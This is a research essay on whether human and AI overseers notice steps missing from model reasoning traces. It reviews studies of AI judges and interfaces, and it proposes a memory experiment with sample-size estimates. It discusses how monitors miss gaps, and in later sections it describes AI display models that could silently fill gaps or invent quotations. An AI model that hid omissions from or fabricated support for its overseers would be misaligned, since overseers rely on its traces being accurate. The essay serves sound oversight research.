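When the AI judge wrote out each step, it caught every invalid proof and judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly overall. Judging one sentence at a time gave the same score, so much of the benefit may come from reading in small pieces. The three valid proofs the judge rejected when writing out steps relied on conventions that experts leave unstated, such as that a certain kind of group is always linear. A judge that refuses to make assumptions will also reject some valid proofs whose gaps experts fill correctly.

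### Deciding which gaps to report

A judge that reported every unstated step would overwhelm its readers with trivial ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to report a suspicious step as a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply the missing justification using only standard methods.

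A model lists possible errors by applying this rule first to the whole solution and then to smaller parts of it. The system then judges each suspected error separately, deciding whether it is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats that judgment 16 times and rejects the solution if it finds any one error serious often enough.

With the open model gpt-oss-120b, this method rejected 58% of invalid research-level proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. A vote among 16 ordinary judgments by the same model rejected 36%. These figures cover every kind of error, and the researchers didn't test the two questions on their own, so we can't tell how much the rule helped with missing steps.

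The rule would flag Ana's missing membership but not the missing 16 dollars, so it is more useful to an overseer who is checking the answer than to one who wants to know how the model reached it.

Nie and colleagues also found a solution in which human experts had marked every written step as correct, even though it lacked a whole direction of the proof, which takes up a page in the official solution. The experts labeled the written steps one by one, so they had nowhere to record a missing step.

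### What stronger models might do

Most of these judges are much less capable than the best models of December 2026. Those in *C2-Faith* date from 2025, and the clinical study ran its main tests on a model with reasoning turned off. On a subset of the notes, turning reasoning on raised that model's paired score for omissions from 57% to 67%, but its score for added and altered facts also rose.

Stronger models seem to notice more missing steps. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared a judge built to check completeness with GPT-5.4. In 10 of the 17 cases where they disagreed, the specialized judge accepted a solution that was missing an important step and GPT-5.4 correctly rejected it. But looking only at disagreements can't show which gaps both judges missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 of Sun's proofs correctly when asked to look for flaws and "nontrivial gaps", but Sun suspects that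 its training included online discussion of the proofs.

Nie and colleagues also used their method with frontier models and found real mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they reviewed. The method also caught an error in a draft number theory paper that people and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. Those mistakes weren't necessarily missing steps, and the cases don't show how often the method raises false alarms. None of these studies showed GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 a sound trace with a step deleted.

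### Do people and AI judges miss gaps for the same reason?

Park and colleagues suggest that people and models miss omissions through a "shared mechanism", since neither has anything specific to find. But people and models could find the same task hard for different reasons.

Fox and colleagues cite an explanation that applies only to models. In the 2025 test AbsenceBench, models that could see both the original and edited versions of a document were much worse at finding deletions than insertions. The paper attributes this to attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens, because deleted text leaves no token to draw on. Marking where text had been deleted recovered much of the lost performance.

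People don't always find omissions harder to catch than errors, either. Fox and colleagues describe a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Whether people and AI judges miss the same gaps matters more for oversight. If they do, a human reviewer will catch few of the omissions that an AI judge misses. Park and colleagues gave people and AI judges the same traces, but compared only how often each group caught an error, not whether they missed errors in the same traces.

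## Experiments that would show whether readers fill gaps

A decisive experiment has to distinguish three kinds of overseer who approve the pens trace when it omits the 16-dollar price: those who read on without filling the gap, those who knowingly work out the price themselves, and those who believe afterwards that the price was in the trace.

People have judged traces with deleted steps, but no published experiment seems to have then taken the trace away and tested what readers remembered, or asked them to restate it. Park and colleagues came closest. They meant their yes-or-no question about errors to capture the quick scrutiny people give an explanation they are skimming, and they don't claim it shows a sentence-by-sentence review. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning and say what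 kind they had found. "Missing reasoning step" was one of the five choices but never the right one, because the researchers had planted only wrong calculations and false premises.

### Asking what was in the trace

The simplest test is to remove the trace after readers have approved or rejected it, show them a list of statements, and ask which ones appeared in the trace. This adapts the event-completion experiment by using a sum instead of a kick.

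The test needs a baseline because people can say yes without having filled a gap, as many of Strickland and Keil's viewers did when nothing implied a kick. Readers also forget the wording of a text faster than its meaning. *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences* describes experiments by Sachs in which, up to 27 seconds after a sentence, people often accepted a reworded version but not one that changed its meaning. A reader who remembers only the gist of the pens trace could accept the missing sum as part of it.

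The list therefore needs several kinds of statement:

- a step from the trace, word for word ("Twelve pens are four packs of three");
- a step from the trace, reworded;
- the deleted step ("Four packs cost 16 dollars");
- a true statement that the argument doesn't need ("Six pens cost 8 dollars before the discount");
- a false statement ("Four packs cost 15 dollars").

Readers who fill gaps should accept the price of four packs more often than the price of six pens, because the argument depends on the price of four packs. If readers accept both equally often, they are probably accepting anything that fits the problem.

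Readers also need a way to report that they knowingly filled the gap, so the answer choices should be "in the trace", "not in the trace, but it follows" and "neither". Xuan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar option, "cannot tell", for tests of AI explanations in general.

The list could itself prompt readers to work out the price for the first time, and reading times help to check for this. If the trace appears one sentence at a time, readers who fill the gap as they read should slow down at the sentence after it, as Haviland and Clark's readers did at the sentence about the warm beer.

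### Asking readers to restate the argument

A recognition test finds only the additions that the experimenter thought to test for. An overseer might instead remember reading in the trace that a single pen costs 3 dollars. To catch such additions, an experimenter could ask readers to write out the argument from memory and mark each sentence as something they read or something they worked out.

The useful evidence is in the steps that readers add and how they label them. We can learn very little from the steps they leave out, because people forget most of an argument. In *Prior knowledge in recalling arguments in bioethical dilemmas*, students read a 1,455-word text with 16 arguments about prenatal diagnosis, and a week later they recalled an average of 2.5. People should do better with a short trace after a few minutes, but they could still forget the 16 dollars.

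Those labels will be partly guesses. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas they had worked on with an AI. Its statistical model, which separates remembering a source from guessing it, estimates that participants recognized 86% of the ideas but remembered the source of only 39% of the ones they recognized. Because guesses are often right, these estimates imply that participants would name the source correctly for about 65% of the recognized ideas that involved AI and 74% of those that didn't. A researcher who only counted correct labels would greatly overestimate how often readers remembered the source, so the analysis of the labels "read" and "worked out" needs a similar model.

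### Gaps that readers can't legitimately fill

An experiment should include both recoverable gaps, such as the missing 16 dollars, and unrecoverable ones, such as Ana's missing membership. Park and colleagues suggest a related comparison of missing inferences with facts that people normally leave unsaid.

Memory researchers have a quick test that helps distinguish what follows from a text from what a reader adds to it. People who read "The karate champion hit the cinder block" often infer that the block broke. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* explains that a sentence merely hints at an outcome if you can deny the outcome with "but not" and still make sense. The champion could have hit the block but not broken it. In the pens problem, you can't deny that four packs cost 16 dollars without contradicting the problem. If the problem doesn't mention Ana's membership,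 you can deny that she is a member without contradicting anything.

To create the unrecoverable gap, a researcher has to delete any mention of her membership from both the problem and the trace. The researcher should then ask readers separately whether the problem and the trace mentioned it, since a reader could wrongly remember it as part of the problem.

### Asking for explanations and predictions

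Researchers could ask readers to rate their understanding of a trace, explain it, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating wouldn't show whether readers had thought the missing step was in the trace, so this method can only supplement a memory test.

Predictions show what readers expect the model to do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, a model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor does this first without an explanation of the original answer, then with one, so any improvement must come from the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two phases, with human users and AI judges.

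Experimenters could ask readers of the trace that assumes Ana's membership to predict what the model would answer if the problem said she wasn't a member. Readers who think the model checked her membership should predict 16 dollars. Those who noticed that the trace never mentions it should be less sure, and some might predict 12 again. But a reader who missed the gap and thinks the model is good at sums would also predict 16. Predictions can therefore show whether a trace changes what an overseer expects from the model, but they can't separate gap-filling from not noticing the gap.

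### Making a gap that doesn't show

Readers will notice a deletion if the sentences around it no longer fit together. Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, avoided this problem in 17,762 arguments from students' essays. They considered only sentences whose neighbors could plausibly be adjacent, according to a language model. From these, they removed the one that ranked highest for being central to the essay and contributing to its quality score. Human annotators found the edited arguments about as natural as the originals.

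The method would need an extra check for traces, because models often repeat important steps, and deleting one copy leaves no gap. The traces also can't be too short. A different paper with the same main title, *Mind the Gap* (2025), trains models to restore steps deleted from solutions. It avoids solutions with very few steps, because any gap in them is obviously between the question and the answer. By that standard, the pens trace is too short for a real experiment, and so are the traces Lim and colleagues used, which averaged fewer than four steps.

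Park and colleagues had two annotators check their altered traces, and they confirmed the intended flaw in 95.8% of cases and judged 97.5% of the traces still coherent. A new experiment should also ask a separate group whether a careful writer could have left out each missing step. Otherwise, researchers won't know whether readers passed over a real gap or an acceptable shortcut.

### A proposed protocol

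Nobody has run this proposed experiment. It uses 100 problems in arithmetic and everyday reasoning, each with a sound trace of 10 to 15 steps. Each problem has one version with a recoverable gap and another with an unrecoverable gap.

Each reader judges 20 traces, one sentence at a time, decides whether to approve each answer, and earns a bonus for correct decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also gave participants a stake in judging correctly, because people might otherwise accept or reject answers without engaging with the explanations.

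Eighteen of the 20 traces are sound, one has an obvious arithmetic error, and the last is the test trace. Madiraju recommends including known errors like the arithmetic one, because a reader who catches it but misses the deleted step isn't just reluctant to object. Nobody knows how many real traces are flawed, but one or two in 20 is probably closer to what overseers see than half. The proportion matters because people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare.

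Readers fall at random into four groups, which differ only in the last trace:

| What readers see last | Why the experiment needs it |
|---|---|
| The trace with a step deleted | Shows how often readers credit the trace with the missing step |
| The same sentences, shuffled | Keeps the content but breaks up the argument |
| The intact trace | Shows how well readers remember the step when it is there |
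| The problem and answer only | Shows what people guess a hidden trace contained |

After the last trace, each reader does the following:

1. They approve or reject the answer and rate their understanding from 1 to 7, as they did for every other trace.
2. The trace disappears, and they take an unannounced recognition test with the three choices described above. They also rate their confidence in each choice.
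3. They predict the model's answer after a change to one premise.
4. The trace returns, and they say whether it lacks a step that its answer needs. If so, they write the step. Then they rate their understanding again.

Readers who saw only the answer have to guess in the recognition test, and they skip the last stage. Another 200 readers see the trace with the step deleted and restate the argument instead of taking the recognition test. Different people should do the two tasks because the recognition list would give away the missing step, and restating the argument could make readers invent it.

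The main result is how much more often readers place the deleted step "in the trace" when the sentences are in order than when they are shuffled. Each explanation for an approval predicts a different pattern:

| What readers mostly do | Time on the sentence after a recoverable gap | Memory for steps the trace contained | Answer about the deleted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read past the gap | No slower | Good | "In the trace" no more often than with shuffled sentences |
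| Repair it knowingly | Slower | Good | "Not in the trace, but it follows" |
| Fill it | Slower | Good | "In the trace" more often than with shuffled sentences |
| Trust the answer and skim | No slower | Poor | About the same as people who saw only the answer |

Some readers will fill the gap and others won't, so the results would show how common each response is. Suppose 30% of those who read the ordered trace say it contained the deleted step, and 20% of those who read the shuffled trace say the same. If readers of the ordered trace who didn't fill the gap also say yes 20% of the time, the share who filled it is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 12.5%.

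Shuffling makes every step harder to remember and may lead people to guess more. If readers of the shuffled trace also do badly on steps it contained, the group that saw only the answer provides a second baseline.

### How many readers it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 20% at a 5% significance level, the number of readers needed in each group is about

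n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The square brackets contain the variation in people's yes-or-no answers. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.20,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Four groups for each of the two kinds of gap would require 2,320 readers, or 2,520 including those who restate the argument. If each session took 25 minutes, paying all 2,520 readers $24.40 an hour, the rate Xuan and colleagues used, would cost about $26,000.

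The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a difference as large as the one in Strickland and Keil's first experiment, 74% against 51%, would take about 66 people per group. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take about 1,090 per group. Xuan and colleagues planned for 53 people per group, which suited the larger effect they expected and the ten questions each person answered. With one answer per person, an experiment of that size would detect a difference between 30% and 20% only about 22% of the time.

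Testing whether readers fill recoverable gaps more often than unrecoverable ones requires even more readers, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 580 readers per group. With 290 per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points.

### What changes when readers judge several test traces

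These calculations assume that each reader judges one test trace. Asking each person many questions, as Levy and colleagues did, is much cheaper, but one person's answers tend to be alike, partly because some people say yes to almost anything. As a result, m answers from one person give only as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person.

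If one reader's answers to different traces have a correlation of 0.2, giving each reader four test traces would reduce the group needed from 290 people to 116. Twenty traces would reduce it to 70, and adding more could not reduce it below 58. Showing each reader both ordered and shuffled traces would reduce the group more, because a reader's general tendency to say yes would affect both conditions equally.

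After one recognition test, readers will also know what to look for in the next trace and will read it differently. *Validation of illustrated texts* avoided this by having people judge the consistency of 20 stories before an unannounced memory test on all of them. The test couldn't affect their judgments, but it came long after they read the first stories, and judging a story may have changed how they remembered it.

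Traces differ from one another, just as readers do. If the effect of deleting a step has a standard deviation of 15 points across traces, this variation alone gives an experiment with 10 traces a standard error of nearly 5 points, however many people take part. With 100 traces, it falls to 1.5 points. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between both readers and traces, as Xuan and colleagues did for readers and questions.

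Expert readers are too scarce to recruit 290 per group, so each would have to judge several test traces. If each judged four, the ordered and shuffled groups would need a total of 232 experts to test one kind of gap. That many would be hard to recruit, but Inglis and colleagues got 109 research mathematicians to judge a proof. The extra test traces would either make flawed traces a larger share of each session or make the sessions longer. If knowledge mainly helps people fill gaps, experts should say more often than lay readers that a deleted step was "in the trace". If it mainly helps them notice gaps, experts should say more often that the step follows but wasn't there.

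### Longer traces and natural gaps

Real traces can run to thousands of words, and memory research shows an experiment can use texts that long. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, people read a 3,772-word book chapter to evaluate how well it taught its subject, without knowing that a memory test would follow. Overseers already have a similar cover task in deciding whether to approve the answer.

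People read some parts of a long trace more closely than others. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants concentrated on the model's initial plan, others on key assumptions or results, and others on signs of difficulty such as repetition. They also found long traces overwhelming. A reader who skips the page with the gap can't fill the gap while reading, so a test with long traces should record how long readers spend on each page and ask them about the sentences on either side of the gap.

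Planted gaps may also differ from the ones models leave. One participant complained that some steps in real traces "make abrupt jumps", which a carefully smoothed deletion wouldn't do. Researchers could also have experts find gaps in real traces and write in the missing steps, creating an intact version for comparison. The experts would miss some gaps, probably the least noticeable ones, so planted gaps would still be needed.

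Readers also can't see the trace during the recognition test, whereas an overseer can usually reread it. A follow-up could leave the trace on the screen and ask readers to highlight where it gives the price of four packs. Readers who looked for that sentence would probably find it missing. This would measure how easily readers correct the mistake when asked to check, but not how often they make it unprompted.

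Experiments on AI overseers also need a version like this, because a model usually still has the trace in its context when it answers. The experimenter could ask the model to quote the sentence that gives the price. If it made up a quotation, or attributed the price to a sentence that doesn't mention it, it would have credited the trace with a step it doesn't contain. Giving people and AI judges the same 100 traces would also show whether they make mistakes on the same ones.

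## Interface changes that could expose gaps

A reader who misses the deleted 16 dollars in plain text might notice the omission in a different layout, so the proposed experiment could also compare ways of displaying a trace. Researchers have already tried changing how the model organizes its reasoning, letting readers click through it, making readers do more of the work, and marking steps that lack support.

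Only one of these studies deliberately included missing steps. The two that counted how often people found mistakes in a model's reasoning mostly planted other kinds of errors, such as a wrong sum. Their results are weak evidence about whether people notice missing steps, since Park and colleagues' participants reported contradictions far more often than omissions.

### Changing the format

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write solutions to the same problems in six formats and asked 50 people from university classes to find errors in the solutions. Each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions had a planted error and the others were correct.

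| Format | Picked the wrong step correctly | Reported an error in a sound trace | Chose it as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 22% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 22% |
| Several solutions and a vote | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 6% |
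| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 26% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was one of the worst for finding the error. The gap between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 is large enough to take seriously, even in a small study. The same two formats differed by only three responses in false alarms, which could easily be chance.

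The first column counts only people who named a step. In every format, people noticed that something was wrong in 92 to 96% of the flawed traces, so the format mattered more for finding the error than for suspecting one. The study's design probably helped them notice, because they saw the same problem six times and could compare flawed versions with sound ones, while an overseer usually has only one trace.

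Lim and colleagues offered participants "missing reasoning step" as an answer but never removed a step. Their results suggest that a menu of error types would be a poor way to measure whether people notice omissions. Participants picked the right step in 109 responses, but also named the right kind of error in only 43 of them. With the plan format, they picked the right step in 12 responses and named the right kind of error in none of those. Asking people to write out the missing step would be a better test.

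Making the organization more visible also didn't help participants agree on which steps supported the answer. For the series of smaller questions, their agreement on which step introduced an important supporting fact was 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Readers who can't tell what supports an answer will have trouble noticing when that support is missing.

### Making the trace interactive

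*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of displaying solutions to grade-school math problems, and plain text performed worst. Each of the 125 students checked ten solutions in one of the four displays. The three interactive displays put the problem and a short list of its numbers next to the solution, gave each quantity its own color, and let students step through the reasoning with buttons. One showed the solution as separate text steps, another as lines of simple code, and the third as a graph with boxes for quantities and arrows for the operations connecting them.

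| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so someone who objected to all of them would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than every group. The second column is better evidence because people had to say where the error was, and scores there were 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text. The differences in time between individual displays weren't statistically reliable. The paper also gives the same test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a copying mistake.

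This experiment was too small to show whether a graph exposes missing steps. A missing step was one of its nine types of error, but each person saw only one solution with that error, and there were only about 31 people per display. Detecting a difference as large as the overall one in accuracy between plain text (73.5%) and the graph (85.6%) would take about 170 people per display. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between displays for any single type of error, and Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits extend across types.

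The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, while Zhou and colleagues changed only how people saw the same reasoning. Lim and colleagues' plain traces were short and already split into steps, so they were more like the interactive text than the paragraphs that did badly. Both results would make sense if people check reasoning better when they see each step separately, but don't benefit from extra plans and templates.

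### Finding a way through long traces

Real traces can be much longer than these solutions. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that organizes long traces. An AI model sorts the lines of a trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarizes each phase. Readers click on a phase to see more detailed summaries, and click again to see the original lines. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other puts them on a timeline.

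Eighteen people used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text, with a different problem each time. They described the model's strategy better with the blocks and the timeline, and 17 of them preferred one of these to the raw text, which one person compared to "a book without chapters". But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen got this right with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left little room to improve. The researchers also didn't plant errors or remove steps.

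Participants also rated how logically sound the reasoning was. The median rating was 5 out of 5 with the blocks and 4 with the raw text, although the underlying traces were the same. The difference could be chance with so few people, but we would also expect it if a tidy layout makes reasoning look sounder than it is.

*When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a system that also marks suspicious steps. An AI model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and lists the earlier sentences each one depends on. The system checks factual claims against web searches. To check the logic, it translates each claim and its premises into formal logic and uses a program called Z3 to test whether the claim follows. Z3 doesn't supply common-sense premises, so even a small unstated assumption can make a step fail. Readers see suspicious steps in red, with lines connecting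 them to the steps they affect.

*When the Chain Breaks* reports that sixteen people tried its system on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. No group read the traces as plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't show that the system helped people find more errors. The display did lead one participant to an omission in one trace. The model had to work out which New York Yankee had the most walks in 1977. It collected facts about one candidate, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison. The participant noticed because the display showed a group of seemingly important steps with no connection to the final answer.

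### Making the reader do some of the work

Overseers can also learn to read differently. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension*, gave mathematics students a booklet that trained them to explain proofs to themselves. According to a guide from Loughborough University, where the researchers worked, the booklet teaches students to question their understanding of each statement and to connect it to other statements and to what they already know. It also teaches them to distinguish explaining a line from rewording it or telling themselves they understand it. A typical student finishes the booklet in about 20 minutes.

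Trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher than untrained students on a comprehension test. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of untrained students. A second experiment found that training made students shift their attention around a proof more often. In a third experiment, 15 minutes of training during a lecture also improved comprehension, and the benefit lasted.

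Hodds and colleagues measured how well students understood complete proofs, not whether they noticed missing steps. The training could even encourage readers to fill gaps. A reader who stops to explain why Ana pays 12 dollars will work out that the packs cost 16, and may later remember reading that price. To prevent this, readers could note whether each part of their explanation came from the problem, the trace or their own reasoning. Yifeng Sun's AI judge, which writes out each step of a proof, keeps a similar record.

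Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. One made people ask for the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third had them make their own decision before seeing it. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

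Asking overseers to solve a problem before they read the trace should help most with unrecoverable gaps. If the problem doesn't mention Ana's membership, an overseer who solves it first will get 16 dollars, see that the model got 12, and look for the reason. If the trace only skips the price of the packs, the overseer and the model will both get 12, and the overseer may stop checking. Writing down the steps as well as the answer could help, because the overseer could compare their steps with the trace and see that the trace leaves out the 16 dollars.

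Fernandes and colleagues found that people rarely work this way unless asked. The method also requires an overseer who can solve the problem, and it wouldn't reveal that a professor's opinion had influenced the model.

### Showing what each step depends on

Gaps might be easier to see if the display listed the support for each step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had AI models link each step of a math solution to its premises, defined as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. An AI judge then checked whether the step followed from those premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.

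With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy in classifying steps rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on one set of grade-school problems, and from 66.5% to 76.5% on competition problems. Much of the improvement came from steps that are valid in themselves but depend on an earlier mistake. In wrong solutions to the grade-school problems, GPT-4o identified 13% of these steps when it saw the whole solution and 45% when the system used the links. However, its accuracy on competition solutions with a correct answer fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

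These tests didn't involve human readers or deleted steps. For overseers, the links might be more useful as part of the display. Suppose the problem doesn't say whether Ana is a member, and the trace reads: "Twelve pens are four packs of three. Taking off 25 percent leaves 12 dollars." The overseer could see this:

| What the model wrote | What it depends on | Where that comes from |
|---|---|---|
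| "Twelve pens are four packs of three." | Ana buys twelve pens | The problem |
| | Pens come in packs of three | The problem |
| "Taking off 25 percent leaves 12 dollars." | Members get 25 percent off | The problem |
| | Four packs cost 16 dollars | **Not written, but follows from the problem** |
| | Ana is a member | **No source found** |

The overseer can check the sum and move on, but approving the answer would mean accepting a fact that nobody has provided. Participants who used ReasonDiag asked for a similar distinction between steps that lack evidence and steps that the evidence contradicts.

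An omitted influence, such as a professor's opinion, wouldn't appear in the table, because no step in the argument depends on it.

The model that adds the links will make mistakes. On the competition problems, GPT-4o found about 90% of the correct links, but about 30% of the links it gave were wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues prefer too many links to too few, because a missing link can make a sound step impossible to verify. For an overseer looking for gaps, however, an extra link can be worse, because it makes an unsupported step look supported.

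Their results also suggest caution about testing these interfaces with planted errors. When GPT-4o saw whole solutions to the grade-school problems, it classified 75% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors but only 54% in solutions that a model had got wrong by itself. If people show a similar difference, tests with planted errors will make these interfaces look more useful than they are.

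### Saying what a summary leaves out

A summary could come with a note about what it omits:

> Ana is a member, so her twelve pens cost 12 dollars.
>
> *Not included in this summary: the price of four packs, and an earlier attempt that forgot the discount.*

Finding what a summary leaves out should be easier than finding gaps in the raw trace, because the provider has the full text to compare with the summary. A system could list the important points in the trace and look for each one in the summary, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes.

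Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that such notes are enough. They argue that listing everything an explanation leaves out is impractical and would overwhelm people, who also have to understand the warnings and know how to use them. They suggest adding a second explanation that supplies the information people tend to infer wrongly. The later Explanation Navigator experiment gives this some support, since people improved more when they got a suitable explanation as well as a warning.

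For a summary, the equivalent would be a link from each omitted item to the relevant part of the trace. Companies that hide raw traces to stop rivals from copying their models may not want to offer these links. The note could also mislead readers who took it for a full list of what was missing, because it wouldn't cover anything the raw trace had left out.

### When the display fills the gap

An AI model that builds a display from a trace can fill the gap that the display should expose. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a model sorts the solution into facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables, which a model then turns into the display. If a trace goes straight from four packs to 12 dollars, the graph needs a box for the price before the discount, and the model could easily put 16 in it. The overseer would then see a complete argument and assume that the original model had written all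 of it. ReasonDiag has a similar weakness, because a step with a gap will pass if the model that translates the sentences into logic adds "Ana is a member".

In the system that Felder and colleagues built, the AI model supplies only line numbers, labels and summaries, and ordinary software copies in the original lines, so the model can't add a step to them. But readers see two levels of summary before they reach those lines, and either could hide a gap. One participant liked being able to "just choose which part I'm interested in", which makes it easy to skip the part where something is missing. A display for finding gaps should probably show the original lines first and put anything the display adds in a different color.

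### False alarms and time

Automatic flags can waste an overseer's attention. On 13 traces that people had checked sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag flagged an average of 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt flagged 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag's designers accepted more false alarms because a user who isn't warned about an error may have to search the whole trace for it. About 44% of the false alarms came from flags spreading from a wrongly flagged step to later steps that depended on it. A reader can clear these together by checking the early step. But someone who has dismissed many false flags may start to dismiss correct ones.

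Overseers may also trust unflagged traces too much. A judge that did as well as the best version of Park and colleagues' judge would leave about a fifth of the gaps unflagged, so overseers who read only the flagged traces would never see them. If 5% of traces lacked an important step, only about one in six flagged traces would have a gap.

The interactive displays didn't reliably slow people down in either experiment that timed them. Solving each problem first or checking the source of every premise could take much longer. Anthropic's researchers review few enough trajectories that they could probably do both. A customer deciding whether to let a paused agent continue has less reason to spend the time and less information to check.
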